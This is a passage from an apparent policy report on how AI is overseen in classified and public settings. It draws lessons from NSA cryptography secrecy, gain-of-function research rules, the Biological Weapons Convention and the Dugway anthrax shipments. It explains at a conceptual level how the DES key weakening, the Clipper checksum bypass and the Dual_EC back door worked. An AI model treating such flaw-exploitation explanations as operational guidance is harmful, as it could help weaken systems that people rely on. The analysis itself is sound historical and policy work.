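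Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, add that testers need to know how safe a system must be. They draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found risk analysis. Starr proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed, similar to the ordinary risks of life. He thought engineers should estimate the danger and society should decide how much to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both, and justify looser limits by citing an arms race with China.

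A numerical limit would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose model because the Pentagon would need a separate limit for each use. Using a model to draft travel forms carries very different risks from using it to choose targets. Khlaaf and Myers West would probably agree, since they criticise AI evaluations for failing to specify what a system is for. Their criticism also applies to civilian law, because California lets each large developer write its own safety framework. Classified settings are therefore not clearly worse than public ones on this point.

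### Europe

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems used only for defence, but armed forces still set conditions for what they buy. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) quotes Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify, who calls procurement, certification and operational standards "de facto mandatory" for defence systems. A supplier that fails to meet these standards loses the sale, but the standards mostly protect the buyer, and a system can meet them without anyone having examined its effects on civilians.

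The EU also pays for military AI through its European Defence Fund. It has put €18 million into FaRADAI, a project on AI that can adapt when military data is scarce, and €13.5 million into EU-GUARDIAN, which automates responses to cyberattacks on military networks. Besliu reports that once such a project ends, no EU institution has the authority to track what happens to the system. A Commission spokesman told her that the fund is a research and development instrument and "does not go further than that". Gambula says that national sovereignty prevents American-style central oversight, so each member state decides which common standards to apply.

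Where oversight is missing at EU level, a national defence ministry, parliament or auditor may still provide it. But a system developed by companies in several countries could face different checks in each. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi says that if regulators first see a military system when it enters civilian use, it is too late for them to examine fully how its makers collected data and trained it. Besliu contrasts Europe with the Pentagon, whose AI office oversees systems from development to deployment. The comparison is somewhat generous to the Pentagon, because that office also promotes AI and signed the 2025 agreements with developers.

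These European projects develop specialised tools, so they provide little evidence about frontier models. The closest European case is the French armed forces' agreement with Mistral, where French institutions would be mainly responsible for oversight.

### Public and classified settings compared

In the United States, the evidence supports the claim that AI is less overseen in classified settings, mainly because fewer people can see the work and most of them answer to the organization using the AI. The gap is smaller when classified use is compared with a company's internal use of an unreleased model, which neither the public nor a congressional committee can normally examine. The table compares a commercially released model with one on a Pentagon classified network.

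| | Public setting | Classified setting |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Anyone can try the model, and state laws require some public reports. Federal test results and the voluntary framework are mostly secret | Users and reviewers with clearances can see it, and committees can ask for briefings. The public relies on redacted contracts and leaks |
| Independence | Academics, journalists and rival companies choose what to test. The administration controls CAISI's leadership and reportedly its publications | Most reviewers answer to the defence secretary. Congress does not, and inspectors general have partial protection |
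| Expertise | Many AI researchers, but few who know nuclear secrets or unpublished hacking methods | Weapons and cyber specialists, but an operational testing office with half its former staff |
| Power to stop | The developer can withdraw the model at once. Courts and regulators can act, and Commerce forced a withdrawal in June 2026 | Commanders and the defence secretary can act at once, and Congress can cut off money. The developer needs approval to disable or materially change the model |

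## What happened when governments kept cryptography secret?

Military AI programmes are too new to show what decades of secrecy do to a technology, but cryptography, the mathematics of codes, has a much longer record. After the Second World War, American and British intelligence agencies did nearly all the advanced work. By 2000, universities and companies were doing most of the publicly visible work. Enough of the agencies' secret work has since become public to compare it with open work on the same problems.

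The National Security Agency (NSA) breaks foreign codes and protects American ones. It kept its early lead because, according to its partly declassified internal history, only governments had the resources to do cryptography seriously. Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories turned cryptography into an academic subject with a paper in 1948, but it had almost no commercial customers until banks began installing cash machines around 1970.

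### Two discoveries of public-key cryptography

In public-key cryptography, each person has two mathematically linked keys, one published and one kept private. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, so strangers can communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

James Ellis proposed public-key cryptography in 1970 in an internal report at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* (Schneier, 1998) traces Ellis's inspiration to a wartime Bell engineer, who had suggested that the receiver of a call could protect it by adding noise to the line. Two younger GCHQ mathematicians made the idea practical. Clifford Cocks found the method now called RSA in 1973, reportedly in a single evening, and Malcolm Williamson found another soon afterwards. GCHQ kept all of this secret until 1997.

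Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford knew nothing of this work when they published the idea in 1976, along with the method Williamson had found. Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT published RSA the next year. Diffie has since accepted that GCHQ made the discovery independently, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*.

GCHQ was therefore two to six years ahead, depending on which step one counts, but it made little use of its lead. It also seems to have missed digital signatures, which let a recipient check who sent a message. The Department of Defense's *Whitfield Diffie Cryptologic Iconoclast* credits that idea to Diffie and Hellman and describes the two ideas together as the foundation of most security on the internet. After MIT published RSA, the NSA used it in its own secure telephones.

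### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, now NIST, asked companies for a way to encrypt unclassified government data. IBM already had a suitable design because a bank had asked it to protect cash machines. The NSA gave IBM's Walter Tuchman a security clearance and worked with him on the design, which became the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1977.

The NSA wanted DES to be strong, but not too strong. The Soviet Union had been intercepting American government and defence industry phone calls on a large scale, so the country had good reason to improve its encryption. But foreign governments and drug traffickers could use a public standard too. The NSA's internal history describes a debate over whether DES could resist everything except an expensive brute-force attack, in which a computer tries every possible key. The agency helped IBM protect DES against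 faster attacks, but also tried to persuade the company to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and they compromised on 56.

Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker must try. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second. At that speed, trying every key takes:

- 52 minutes for a 48-bit key, which the NSA wanted
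- 9 days for a 56-bit key, which DES used
- 6.5 years for a 64-bit key, which IBM started with

Officials have described the NSA's role more favorably. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) found that the agency "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and did not tamper with the design. Richard George, who helped evaluate DES for the NSA, said the goal had been to make it as strong as possible, according to Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011). The internal history is more credible about the key size because the NSA wrote it for readers with clearances and had no reason to invent an embarrassing motive. But George also said the evaluators never expected DES to last so long, and most scientists the committee consulted thought it would be adequate for at least five to ten years.

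Outside critics were right to worry about the key. The design's eight tables, called S-boxes, turned out to be unusually strong, though some critics had suspected that the NSA had hidden a back door in them.

The evidence came from an attack called differential cryptanalysis. DES scrambles a message in 16 rounds, and in each round every table replaces six bits with four. The attacker gets the target machine to encrypt two messages that differ in a chosen way. Both messages mix with the same secret key, which cancels out when they are compared, so the attacker knows the difference between the two inputs to a table without knowing the key. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how it will pass through the later rounds. With enough pairs, this reveals the key.

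The public learned of differential cryptanalysis around 1990, when *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir) showed that it could break versions of DES with up to 15 rounds faster than brute force. IBM had known about the attack since 1974. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994) describes how Coppersmith and his IBM colleagues chose DES's substitution tables to resist it. For any nonzero difference between two inputs to a table, no more than 8 of the 32 input pairs could produce the same output difference. The attack therefore needs over 100 trillion messages chosen by the attacker to break the full 16 rounds, far too many to collect in practice.

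Secret review thus weakened the key and probably strengthened the tables, although it is unclear how much the NSA contributed to their strength. The agency's history describes the tables as joint work, the Senate committee called the NSA's help indirect, and Coppersmith mainly credits IBM.

IBM kept the attack secret after talks with the NSA, which did not want other countries to learn it. As a result, IBM could not answer the suspicions about a back door, because explaining the tables would have revealed the attack. The secrecy also meant that other companies kept designing ciphers without knowing what to defend against. The Japanese phone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and researchers soon broke it with the same kind of attack.

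### Attempts to hold research back

One way the NSA tried to slow open research in the 1970s was through research grants. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much American university research, was funding Hellman and Rivest. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF to discuss these grants, but the NSF refused to let the NSA control future ones. Reviewing applications might not have helped the NSA anyway. It had already seen Rivest's, but the wording was so general that its reviewers returned it without comment, not realising it could lead to a technique they still considered secret.

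In July 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, warned the engineering society IEEE that papers at its upcoming symposium might need government approval under arms export rules. The Senate committee found that he had acted on his own. According to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the symposium went ahead, and professors presented some of their students' papers so that the presenters would have the support of the universities' lawyers. The government took no action.

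In 1978 the government turned to the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid an inventor to disclose the contents of a patent application. George Davida of the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee received a secrecy order for an encryption device about six months after his university applied for the patent. Another order covered the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler that cost about $100. Time magazine reported that the NSA had offered the phasorphone's inventors research contracts and then consulting work, and that they had refused both. NSA staff disagreed about whether the device was dangerous, and the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, chose to "err on the side of national security" (quoted in *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s*, 2021). The government lifted both orders within months, after public protests.

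Inman also wanted a law letting a new board restrict the spread of sensitive cryptographic material for up to five years, with prison for offenders. The proposal failed in Congress. He had more success when he met with faculty critics at Berkeley. After a hostile first hour, the vice chancellor asked the critics to suppose that Inman was telling the truth about the danger, and they began to discuss compromises.

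These talks led to a study group of academics and officials, which in 1981 proposed voluntary prepublication review. Researchers would send papers to the NSA, which could request changes but not require them. Davida, a member, dissented. The arrangement worked better on companies than on professors, probably because companies had more to lose by offending the government. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper on ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle after the NSA objected. The activist John Gilmore obtained a copy and posted it online.

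Export controls on products lasted much longer. In the early 1990s, American companies could easily get permission to export encryption software only if it used weak keys, typically 40 bits long. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, used about 120 ordinary computers to break a message encrypted by the export version of Netscape's web browser in eight days. The 1998 machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds. The government dropped most of the controls in 2000.

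Export controls moved some encryption work out of the government's reach. In 1999 RSA opened an Australian subsidiary, where foreign programmers could write strong encryption for customers worldwide. The controls also made later products less secure. In 2015, researchers showed that many websites and browsers still supported the weak keys that the controls had required for exports, and that an attacker could make them use those keys.

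### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed the Clipper chip, an NSA design that would encrypt phone calls but let the police listen if they had a warrant. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing three things:

- the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key
- the chip's serial number, so that police would know which two halves to request
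- a 16-bit checksum, a short code that the receiving chip used to check that the block was genuine

If the checksum was wrong, the receiving chip would not decrypt the call. This check was supposed to stop people from using the encryption while deleting the part that gave the police access.

A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so roughly one random block in 65,536 will pass the check. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, tested a prototype computer card that used the same system. His program fed the card random blocks until it accepted one, which would take about 42 minutes on average. The user could then use the NSA's strong encryption, while the police would intercept a block with no usable key. The delay made the trick awkward for phone calls but not for email. A 32-bit checksum would have raised the average to about five years.

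Five outside experts, including Tuchman, had reviewed the chip's secret cipher in 1993 and found no shortcut for breaking it. They seem to have been right, as nobody has published a practical attack on the full cipher since the NSA declassified it in 1998. But their published report covered only the cipher, and Blaze found the flaw in the system around it. Few customers wanted a phone to which the government held the keys, and the government abandoned Clipper within a few years.

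### The Dual_EC random number generator

Encryption keys have to be unpredictable, so software makes them with a random number generator. In 2006 NIST adopted one called Dual_EC, which the NSA had helped write. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. Multiplying a point by a large number is easy, but working out the number from the result is infeasible.

1. The generator holds a secret number, s.
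2. It multiplies Q by s and releases most of the digits of the result as its random output.
3. It multiplies P by s and uses the result to make the next secret number.

Suppose whoever chose the points had also kept a number d such that P = dQ. That person sees some output and guesses the missing digits, which takes about 65,536 tries, to recover the point sQ. Multiplying it by d gives

d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

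which is what the generator uses to make its next secret number. The person can now predict all later output, including other people's encryption keys.

Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed this out in 2007, a little over a year after NIST adopted the generator. They could not show that anyone had d, but the standard did not explain where P and Q came from. NIST kept Dual_EC anyway. In September 2013 newspapers reported that the NSA had put a back door in the standard, citing documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. NIST then advised against using the generator and withdrew it in 2014. Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA has d, though it very likely does.

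A back door can also help someone other than its maker. Juniper, which makes network equipment, used Dual_EC in its firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q with another. Anyone who knew the d matching the new Q could then have read customers' encrypted traffic. Juniper did not disclose the change until 2015.

The NSA influenced numbers in both DES and Dual_EC that nobody would explain. Those numbers made DES stronger but probably made Dual_EC useless against the NSA. Without an explanation, outsiders had no good way to tell whether the NSA had strengthened a standard or weakened it.

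### How open research caught up

Open cryptography grew because people outside the agencies had their own reasons to fund it. IBM had banks as customers, and internet companies needed encryption before people would type credit card numbers into websites. Academics had grants from the NSF, which was part of the government but did not answer to the NSA.

The clearest sign of success is the replacement for DES. In 1997 NIST invited anyone in the world to submit a cipher and let everyone try to break the entries. Fifteen designs qualified, and NIST chose one by two Belgian cryptographers, adopting it in 2001 as the Advanced Encryption Standard. Two years later the US government approved this publicly developed cipher for protecting top secret information.

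This does not prove that open research is ahead, because the public can compare itself only with secrets that have come out. Some took a long time, such as differential cryptanalysis, which outsiders needed about 16 years to rediscover. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that the last American codebreaking successes documented in detail date from the Second World War. The agencies could have a large lead in breaking codes even if they no longer have one in designing them.

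Secrecy alone did not keep the main work in cryptography inside government once there was a civilian market. This is encouraging for AI, where frontier developers already earn far more from civilians than cryptographers did in the 1970s.

### The December 2026 warning

Secret cryptography became news again on 2 December 2026, when three US agencies announced that AI companies had made and disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". According to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers.

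Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed the next day that the discovery was new and valid. The agency had learned of it through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies reported the weaknesses to the government, consulted it on what to disclose, and are not publishing their methods. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

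IBM was in much the same position in 1974, when it knew of a powerful attack and agreed with the NSA not to publish it. The case for secrecy is stronger now, because a published method could expose systems that will take years to replace. But companies and public bodies have to decide which systems to replace first without knowing which algorithms are weak. Soghoian worries that they will rush, which could cost more and take important services offline. Despite the secrecy, Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, has guessed from the NSA's guidance that the discovery may affect a common type of encryption based on 256-bit elliptic curves.

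The NSA may want to control future research too. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, cites two anonymous sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. One said that Anthropic's pause began in October. The agency is considering requiring people in the industry to have security clearances for sensitive work and to let it see significant findings first. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules. VandeHei also describes the request in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026), but is less sure that every company complied. He adds that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models, and he compares the NSA's role to "a secret regulatory regime".

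OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide how such sensitive work happens and who sees it. But *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026) reports that industry figures and independent experts think controls on research would harm national security. Soghoian told Reuters that foreign AI companies would do the research that American ones could not. The history of export controls supports his prediction. One of Reuters' sources warned that a clearance rule could also shut foreign cryptographers out of their own work.

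If the NSA imposed these rules, frontier research would move into a classified setting. That would not show that an exemption had caused the move, because the government would have ordered it. The rules could also hinder safety testing, since Anthropic and OpenAI say they found the weaknesses while checking what their models could do before release.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

If frontier training moved into government and the companies stopped doing it, universities could not catch up as they did in cryptography, because training costs far more. Cocks found RSA in an evening with no equipment, and Diffie and Hellman needed only a modest grant. Even Claude Sonnet 3.7, which was cheap for its time, cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Universities would have to wait for training to become much cheaper or for another country's developers to publish their models.

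Cryptography may be becoming more like AI in this respect. If the best way to find weaknesses is to run an unreleased model, a few organisations with unusual resources will again do the leading work. In the 1950s those organisations were governments, and now they are mostly companies.

A cipher is also much easier to inspect than an AI model. NIST publishes the full design of its encryption standards, which are supposed to be secure even when an attacker knows everything except the key. Shumow and Ferguson found the problem in Dual_EC by reading the standard. Nobody can read a frontier model's weights and see which requests it will refuse, so researchers have to test its behaviour.

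Publishing a flaw also has different effects in AI than in cryptography. Users can replace a broken cipher, though it may take them years. An AI developer can retrain a model or block a new trick, but it cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded or stolen. If the flaw lets people use a model to help make a biological weapon, publishing the details may do more harm than it usually does in cryptography.

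The comparison with cryptography works better for adapting a model than for pretraining one, because adaptation can need only a few dozen chips. Making a model refuse less often for a military customer is closer in cost to designing the Clipper chip than to pretraining, and it carries a similar risk that reviewers will miss a simple mistake. Blaze found the mistake in Clipper because he had a prototype card, but outside researchers have no such access to a model on a classified network.

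## What happened when biological research was regulated unevenly?

Virologists have worked under uneven rules like those that critics of AI security exemptions worry about. In 2014 the US government stopped funding certain dangerous experiments but had no power over the same experiments when someone else paid for them, so researchers had a reason to take the work elsewhere. Military programmes have also long handled the same organisms as civilian laboratories. Their accidents and secrets provide evidence about what can go wrong in a defence setting and whether a legal exemption is to blame.

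### Gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new ability or strengthens one it has. Much of it is harmless, but the disputed kind makes a virus or bacterium cause worse disease, spread more easily or infect new species. Scientists do this to anticipate how viruses might evolve and to prepare vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, an article from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota. The work is dual-use because instructions for making a virus more contagious could help a vaccine designer or a terrorist. A modified virus could also escape by accident.

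The dispute became public in late 2011 over H5N1 bird flu, which had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread between people. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it passed through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. A federal advisory board first asked the journals to leave out some details, then voted in March 2012 for full publication, by only 12 to 6 for one of the papers (Epstein, 2025, *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*). Meanwhile, the researchers and their colleagues had agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days, but the moratorium lasted a year.

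Experts still disagree about the benefits of the research. GAO, Congress's audit office, interviewed eight specialists for *High Risk Research* (2026). Four thought the research had helped produce vaccines or treatments for specific viruses, and four did not. Seven agreed that it can pose safety and security risks.

### The funding pause of 2014 to 2017

In 2014, staff at federal health laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, found vials of smallpox virus that should have been removed 35 years earlier, and contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with H5N1. In response to these accidents, the White House paused federal funding on 17 October for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible through the air. (SARS and MERS are severe lung diseases caused by coronaviruses.) The pause applied to every agency,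 although only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) had funded the ferret work. Epstein writes that including every agency removed any suspicion that another agency could fund what HHS could not.

The pause had a security exception. The head of an agency could let a project continue if it was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". Research that was necessary but could wait for the new rules did not qualify.

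The pause stopped 21 projects, and 10 of them later received funding through case-by-case exemptions, according to Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research*. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, granted the exemptions, so the reason for them was probably public health more often than national security.

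NIH lifted the pause on 19 December 2017. Two more of the frozen projects passed a new review the following year. The researchers may have rewritten or abandoned some of the remaining nine.

### Four reviews in seven years

The review framework that replaced the pause covered "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". These are organisms made more transmissible or harmful that would probably spread uncontrollably among people and cause serious illness or death. A panel above the funding agency had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks, whether a safer method could answer the same question, and whether the organism was a credible source of a future pandemic.

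HHS reviewed four projects in seven years. It approved the two frozen ones with changes, funded only the less dangerous parts of the third, and rejected the fourth in 2024. People who had helped write the policy were surprised by how few it reviewed. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 biosafety professionals said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the definition, but if not, most of the research was escaping review. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) had also found the framework unclear, with gaps that might let research avoid oversight.

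The White House wrote its 2017 guidance for the whole government, including classified work. A 2012 policy on dual-use research covered only unclassified projects, on the reasoning that secret work already had controls on its results. Those controls can keep instructions away from terrorists, but they don't protect laboratory workers from infection.

The 2017 guidance could only recommend that each department create its own review process, and only HHS did. The 2014 pause still barred the other agencies from funding the experiments. Epstein knows of no sign that they had been funding such work.

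Research funded with private or foreign money was a more serious gap. The president can attach conditions to federal grants, but only Congress can restrict what a company or foundation does with its own funds. Foreign laboratories had to follow the rules only on projects with American grants. Congress could have covered private research in a 2022 law on pandemic preparedness, but it limited the relevant section to federally funded work.

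Outsiders could see little of the process, even though the research was unclassified. GAO found that HHS agencies sent the White House details of their risk reviews but did not publish those details. NIH alone supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving organisms and toxins listed as especially dangerous.

### Did the research move?

Nobody appears to have measured whether the pause pushed experiments abroad or towards private funders. A researcher could count papers on altered influenza viruses and coronaviruses before and after 2014, by country and funder. The count would be rough, since scientists publish years after they start a project and disagree about which experiments to include.

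The two best-known laboratories seem to have waited. Kawaoka's team planned to propose experiments it couldn't do during the pause, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Fouchier, who was already outside the United States, hoped to resubmit proposals that officials had approved before the pause and then put on hold. Either scientist could have done related work with other funding in the meantime. But if the pause had made relocation easy, one would expect them in particular to have relocated.

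Virologists had good reasons to wait out the pause. It was temporary, and exemptions were available for urgent work. Virologists also need high-containment laboratories, trained staff and steady funding, so anyone who gave up federal grants to escape the rules would probably have lost far more research than the pause had stopped.

Some people cite American-funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology as an example of risky work moving to China. Scientists there gave a bat coronavirus spike proteins from other bat viruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice with a human receptor. NIH decided that neither the pause nor the 2017 framework covered the grant, but required the work to stop if an altered virus grew to more than ten times the concentration of the original. NIH has said that the viruses in the project were too different from the virus that causes COVID-19 to have given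 rise to it. The origin of the pandemic remains disputed.

The grant is weak evidence of relocation, because a project on Chinese bat viruses had an obvious reason to be in China. It is better evidence that oversight can depend on how terms are defined. In 2021, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, who led the NIH institute responsible, argued about whether the funded work was gain-of-function research. Paul used the term for any work that makes a virus more dangerous, while Fauci used it for work that required the special review. NIH had decided how much oversight its own grant received by applying a loosely worded test.

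### From stricter review to a funding ban

A government-wide policy published in May 2024 was supposed to fix these problems. It applied to every agency and removed earlier exemptions for vaccine development and disease surveillance. But it also dropped what Epstein considers the most important safeguard, the requirement that a new pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), from the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that the government suspended 40 projects that year, about half of them on tuberculosis. Scientists objected that tuberculosis is treatable and spreads slowly.

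The replacement came more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment if they could seriously harm society. These include making an organism more transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, and recreating an extinct one. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones and which might evade immune systems. A single independent body must review borderline projects to confirm that the ban does not cover them.

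The new policy covers more of government than most AI rules do. It applies to scientists in federal laboratories, including contractor-run ones, which the White House's AI rules for agencies leave out. Agencies must also write its terms into every type of research agreement, including "other transactions," the kind of contract the Pentagon used for its AI prototypes.

National security research gets a faster review but no exemption from the ban. If research is "critical to national security" and its potential benefits exceed its risks, an agency can ask for a decision within 30 days instead of 90. The 2014 pause let an agency head waive the rules on security grounds, and the 2024 policy would have allowed temporary waivers during a declared emergency.

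Privately funded research is still mostly outside the rules. A university with federal life-science grants must report dangerous work that others pay for, but a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years, which matters little to a company that never applies for it. Purely computational research is also allowed unless it involves a foreign country or institution on a government list, so a scientist may use AI to design a dangerous virus but may not build it with federal money.

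The ban could cause more relocation than the pause did, because scientists who want to do these experiments no longer have a reason to wait. The ban is too recent to test this. The policy called for the review body to be in place by 18 October 2026 and detailed guidance by 17 November 2026, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept flagged projects on hold until both were ready.

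Critics disagree about whether the policy is too strict. According to an article on 虎嗅网, Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, said the wording is so uncertain that the policy could prove too lax or too severe. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks the aim is to discourage all research on infectious disease.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention allows

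The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans weapons that use germs or toxins. But its members may keep dangerous organisms in types and quantities suited to "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". An army can therefore grow anthrax to test a vaccine.

This allowance works like an exemption by purpose and has the same weakness, since a small stock of anthrax looks much the same whatever its owner intends. The treaty has no inspectors. Members exchange yearly declarations of biodefence work, and a member that suspects another can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each have a veto.

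On 4 September 2001 the New York Times reported on three secret American projects that tested the limits of the allowance. The CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Pentagon experts had assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from equipment that anyone could buy, to see whether a terrorist could do the same. The Pentagon also planned to recreate a genetically altered strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had made, to see whether the American vaccine worked against it. Officials said that the bomb had no fuse and that the two completed projects used only harmless substitutes for germs.

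A senior official told the newspaper that all three projects complied with the treaty, but some officials in the Clinton administration had worried that the bomb violated it. The treaty allows protective work in its clause on germs and toxins, but a separate clause bans equipment "designed to use such agents or toxins for hostile purposes" and does not mention protection. Critics could say that a copy of a Soviet bomb has a hostile design, whoever builds it. The government could answer that it designed its model for a defensive test, and that an object without a fuse is not a weapon. The altered anthrax is easier to defend because testing a vaccine is plainly protective and needs only a small amount.

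No court or international body settled the dispute. The United States had not listed the projects in its yearly declarations, so other countries could not object until the newspaper reported them. Officials told the Times that the need to protect such projects was a significant reason President George W. Bush had rejected a draft agreement under the treaty that summer. The agreement would have required members to declare certain biodefence sites and open them to visits.

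The Soviet Union helped to found the Biological Weapons Convention, then built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Much of it was run by Biopreparat, which the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as a civilian maker of vaccines and medicines. Biopreparat did make some of these products, which gave its scientists an innocent reason to buy fermenters and grow dangerous bacteria. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later wrote that it had employed more than 30,000 people. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, one of its laboratory directors, defected to Britain in 1989.

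Secrecy made the programme dangerous for Soviet citizens too. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, and foreign experts could not disprove this until the Soviet Union collapsed. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the weapons programme in 1992. No exemption had made the work lawful, but the treaty allowed peaceful research, which gave the programme a plausible cover, and no inspector could check whether the work was peaceful.

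### Live anthrax from Dugway

Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, grew anthrax bacteria, treated the spores with gamma radiation to kill them, and sent them to laboratories developing detectors and protective equipment. In May 2015 a laboratory in Maryland found that spores from one of these samples could still grow.

The Pentagon traced the anthrax shipments back more than a decade, and GAO counted 575 of them from 2004 to 2015. The US Army's final count was 194 laboratories in all 50 states, Washington DC, three US territories and nine foreign countries. Earlier totals were lower because some recipients had passed samples on. CIDRAP's *CDC: DoD anthrax errors involved 575 shipments* lists 86 laboratories that received samples from Dugway and another 106 that got them second-hand. Thirty-one American laboratory workers took preventive antibiotics, but nobody is known to have fallen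 ill.

The radiation did not always kill every spore, and Dugway's tests missed the survivors. When the Pentagon retested 33 of Dugway's supposedly dead batches, 17 contained live anthrax, according to a Pentagon account of its July 2015 review. Missing a few spores is easy. Suppose ten survive in a batch and the laboratory checks 5 per cent of the liquid for growth. The chance that the test finds none of them is

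0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

so the batch would pass six times out of ten. A careful laboratory would deal with this by testing more of each batch and by treating every failure as a sign that the killing method was unreliable.

Dugway's leaders ignored several signs of scientific and safety problems despite earlier serious incidents, according to Army Times' *Egregious safety failures at Army lab led to anthrax mistakes* (2016). In its report, the Army criticised a former commander for playing down incidents and sustaining a "complacent atmosphere" (PBS, *Safety flaws at Army lab led to mistaken shipments of live anthrax*). Some employees had "regularly manipulated data" in shipping records to show that samples were harmless, according to *Army Blames 'Complacent' Leadership at Dugway for Anthrax Scandal* (2016).

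Even so, the Army's official inquiry found that no single person or event caused the shipments. Major General Paul Ostrowski, who led it, blamed a combination of "gaps in science, institutional issues and personal accountability", according to Eurasia Review's *Army Investigation Says US Public Never At Risk From ‘Mistaken’ Anthrax Shipments*. The inquiry did not conclusively connect the management failures to the shipments, Federal News Network reports, though it recommended that the Army consider disciplining twelve people. The Army was investigating itself, which is a reason for caution about a finding that spreads the blame so widely, although it did publicly criticise a serving general.

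### Was an exemption to blame?

Dugway's failure happened under federal rules that apply to military as well as civilian laboratories, so it doesn't show that military work is unsafe because the law exempts it. The rules cover anthrax because it is on the federal list of "select agents", the organisms and toxins that the government considers most dangerous. Laboratories that work with select agents must register, and HHS and the Department of Agriculture jointly oversee them.

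The rules had a gap that any laboratory could use. They did not apply to dead organisms, so a laboratory that declared its spores dead could ship them without the usual controls. Dugway's own faulty test therefore exempted its samples from the rules. In 2017 the regulators began requiring laboratories to validate their methods for killing listed organisms.

Civilian laboratories made the same mistake. A shipment of live anthrax within the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the HHS agency that helps enforce the rules, was one of the accidents that led to the 2014 funding pause. The White House then told government laboratories to stop and review their safety procedures, but Dugway's shipments continued into 2015. This suggests weak supervision more than a lack of rules, because other government laboratories had just demonstrated the danger.

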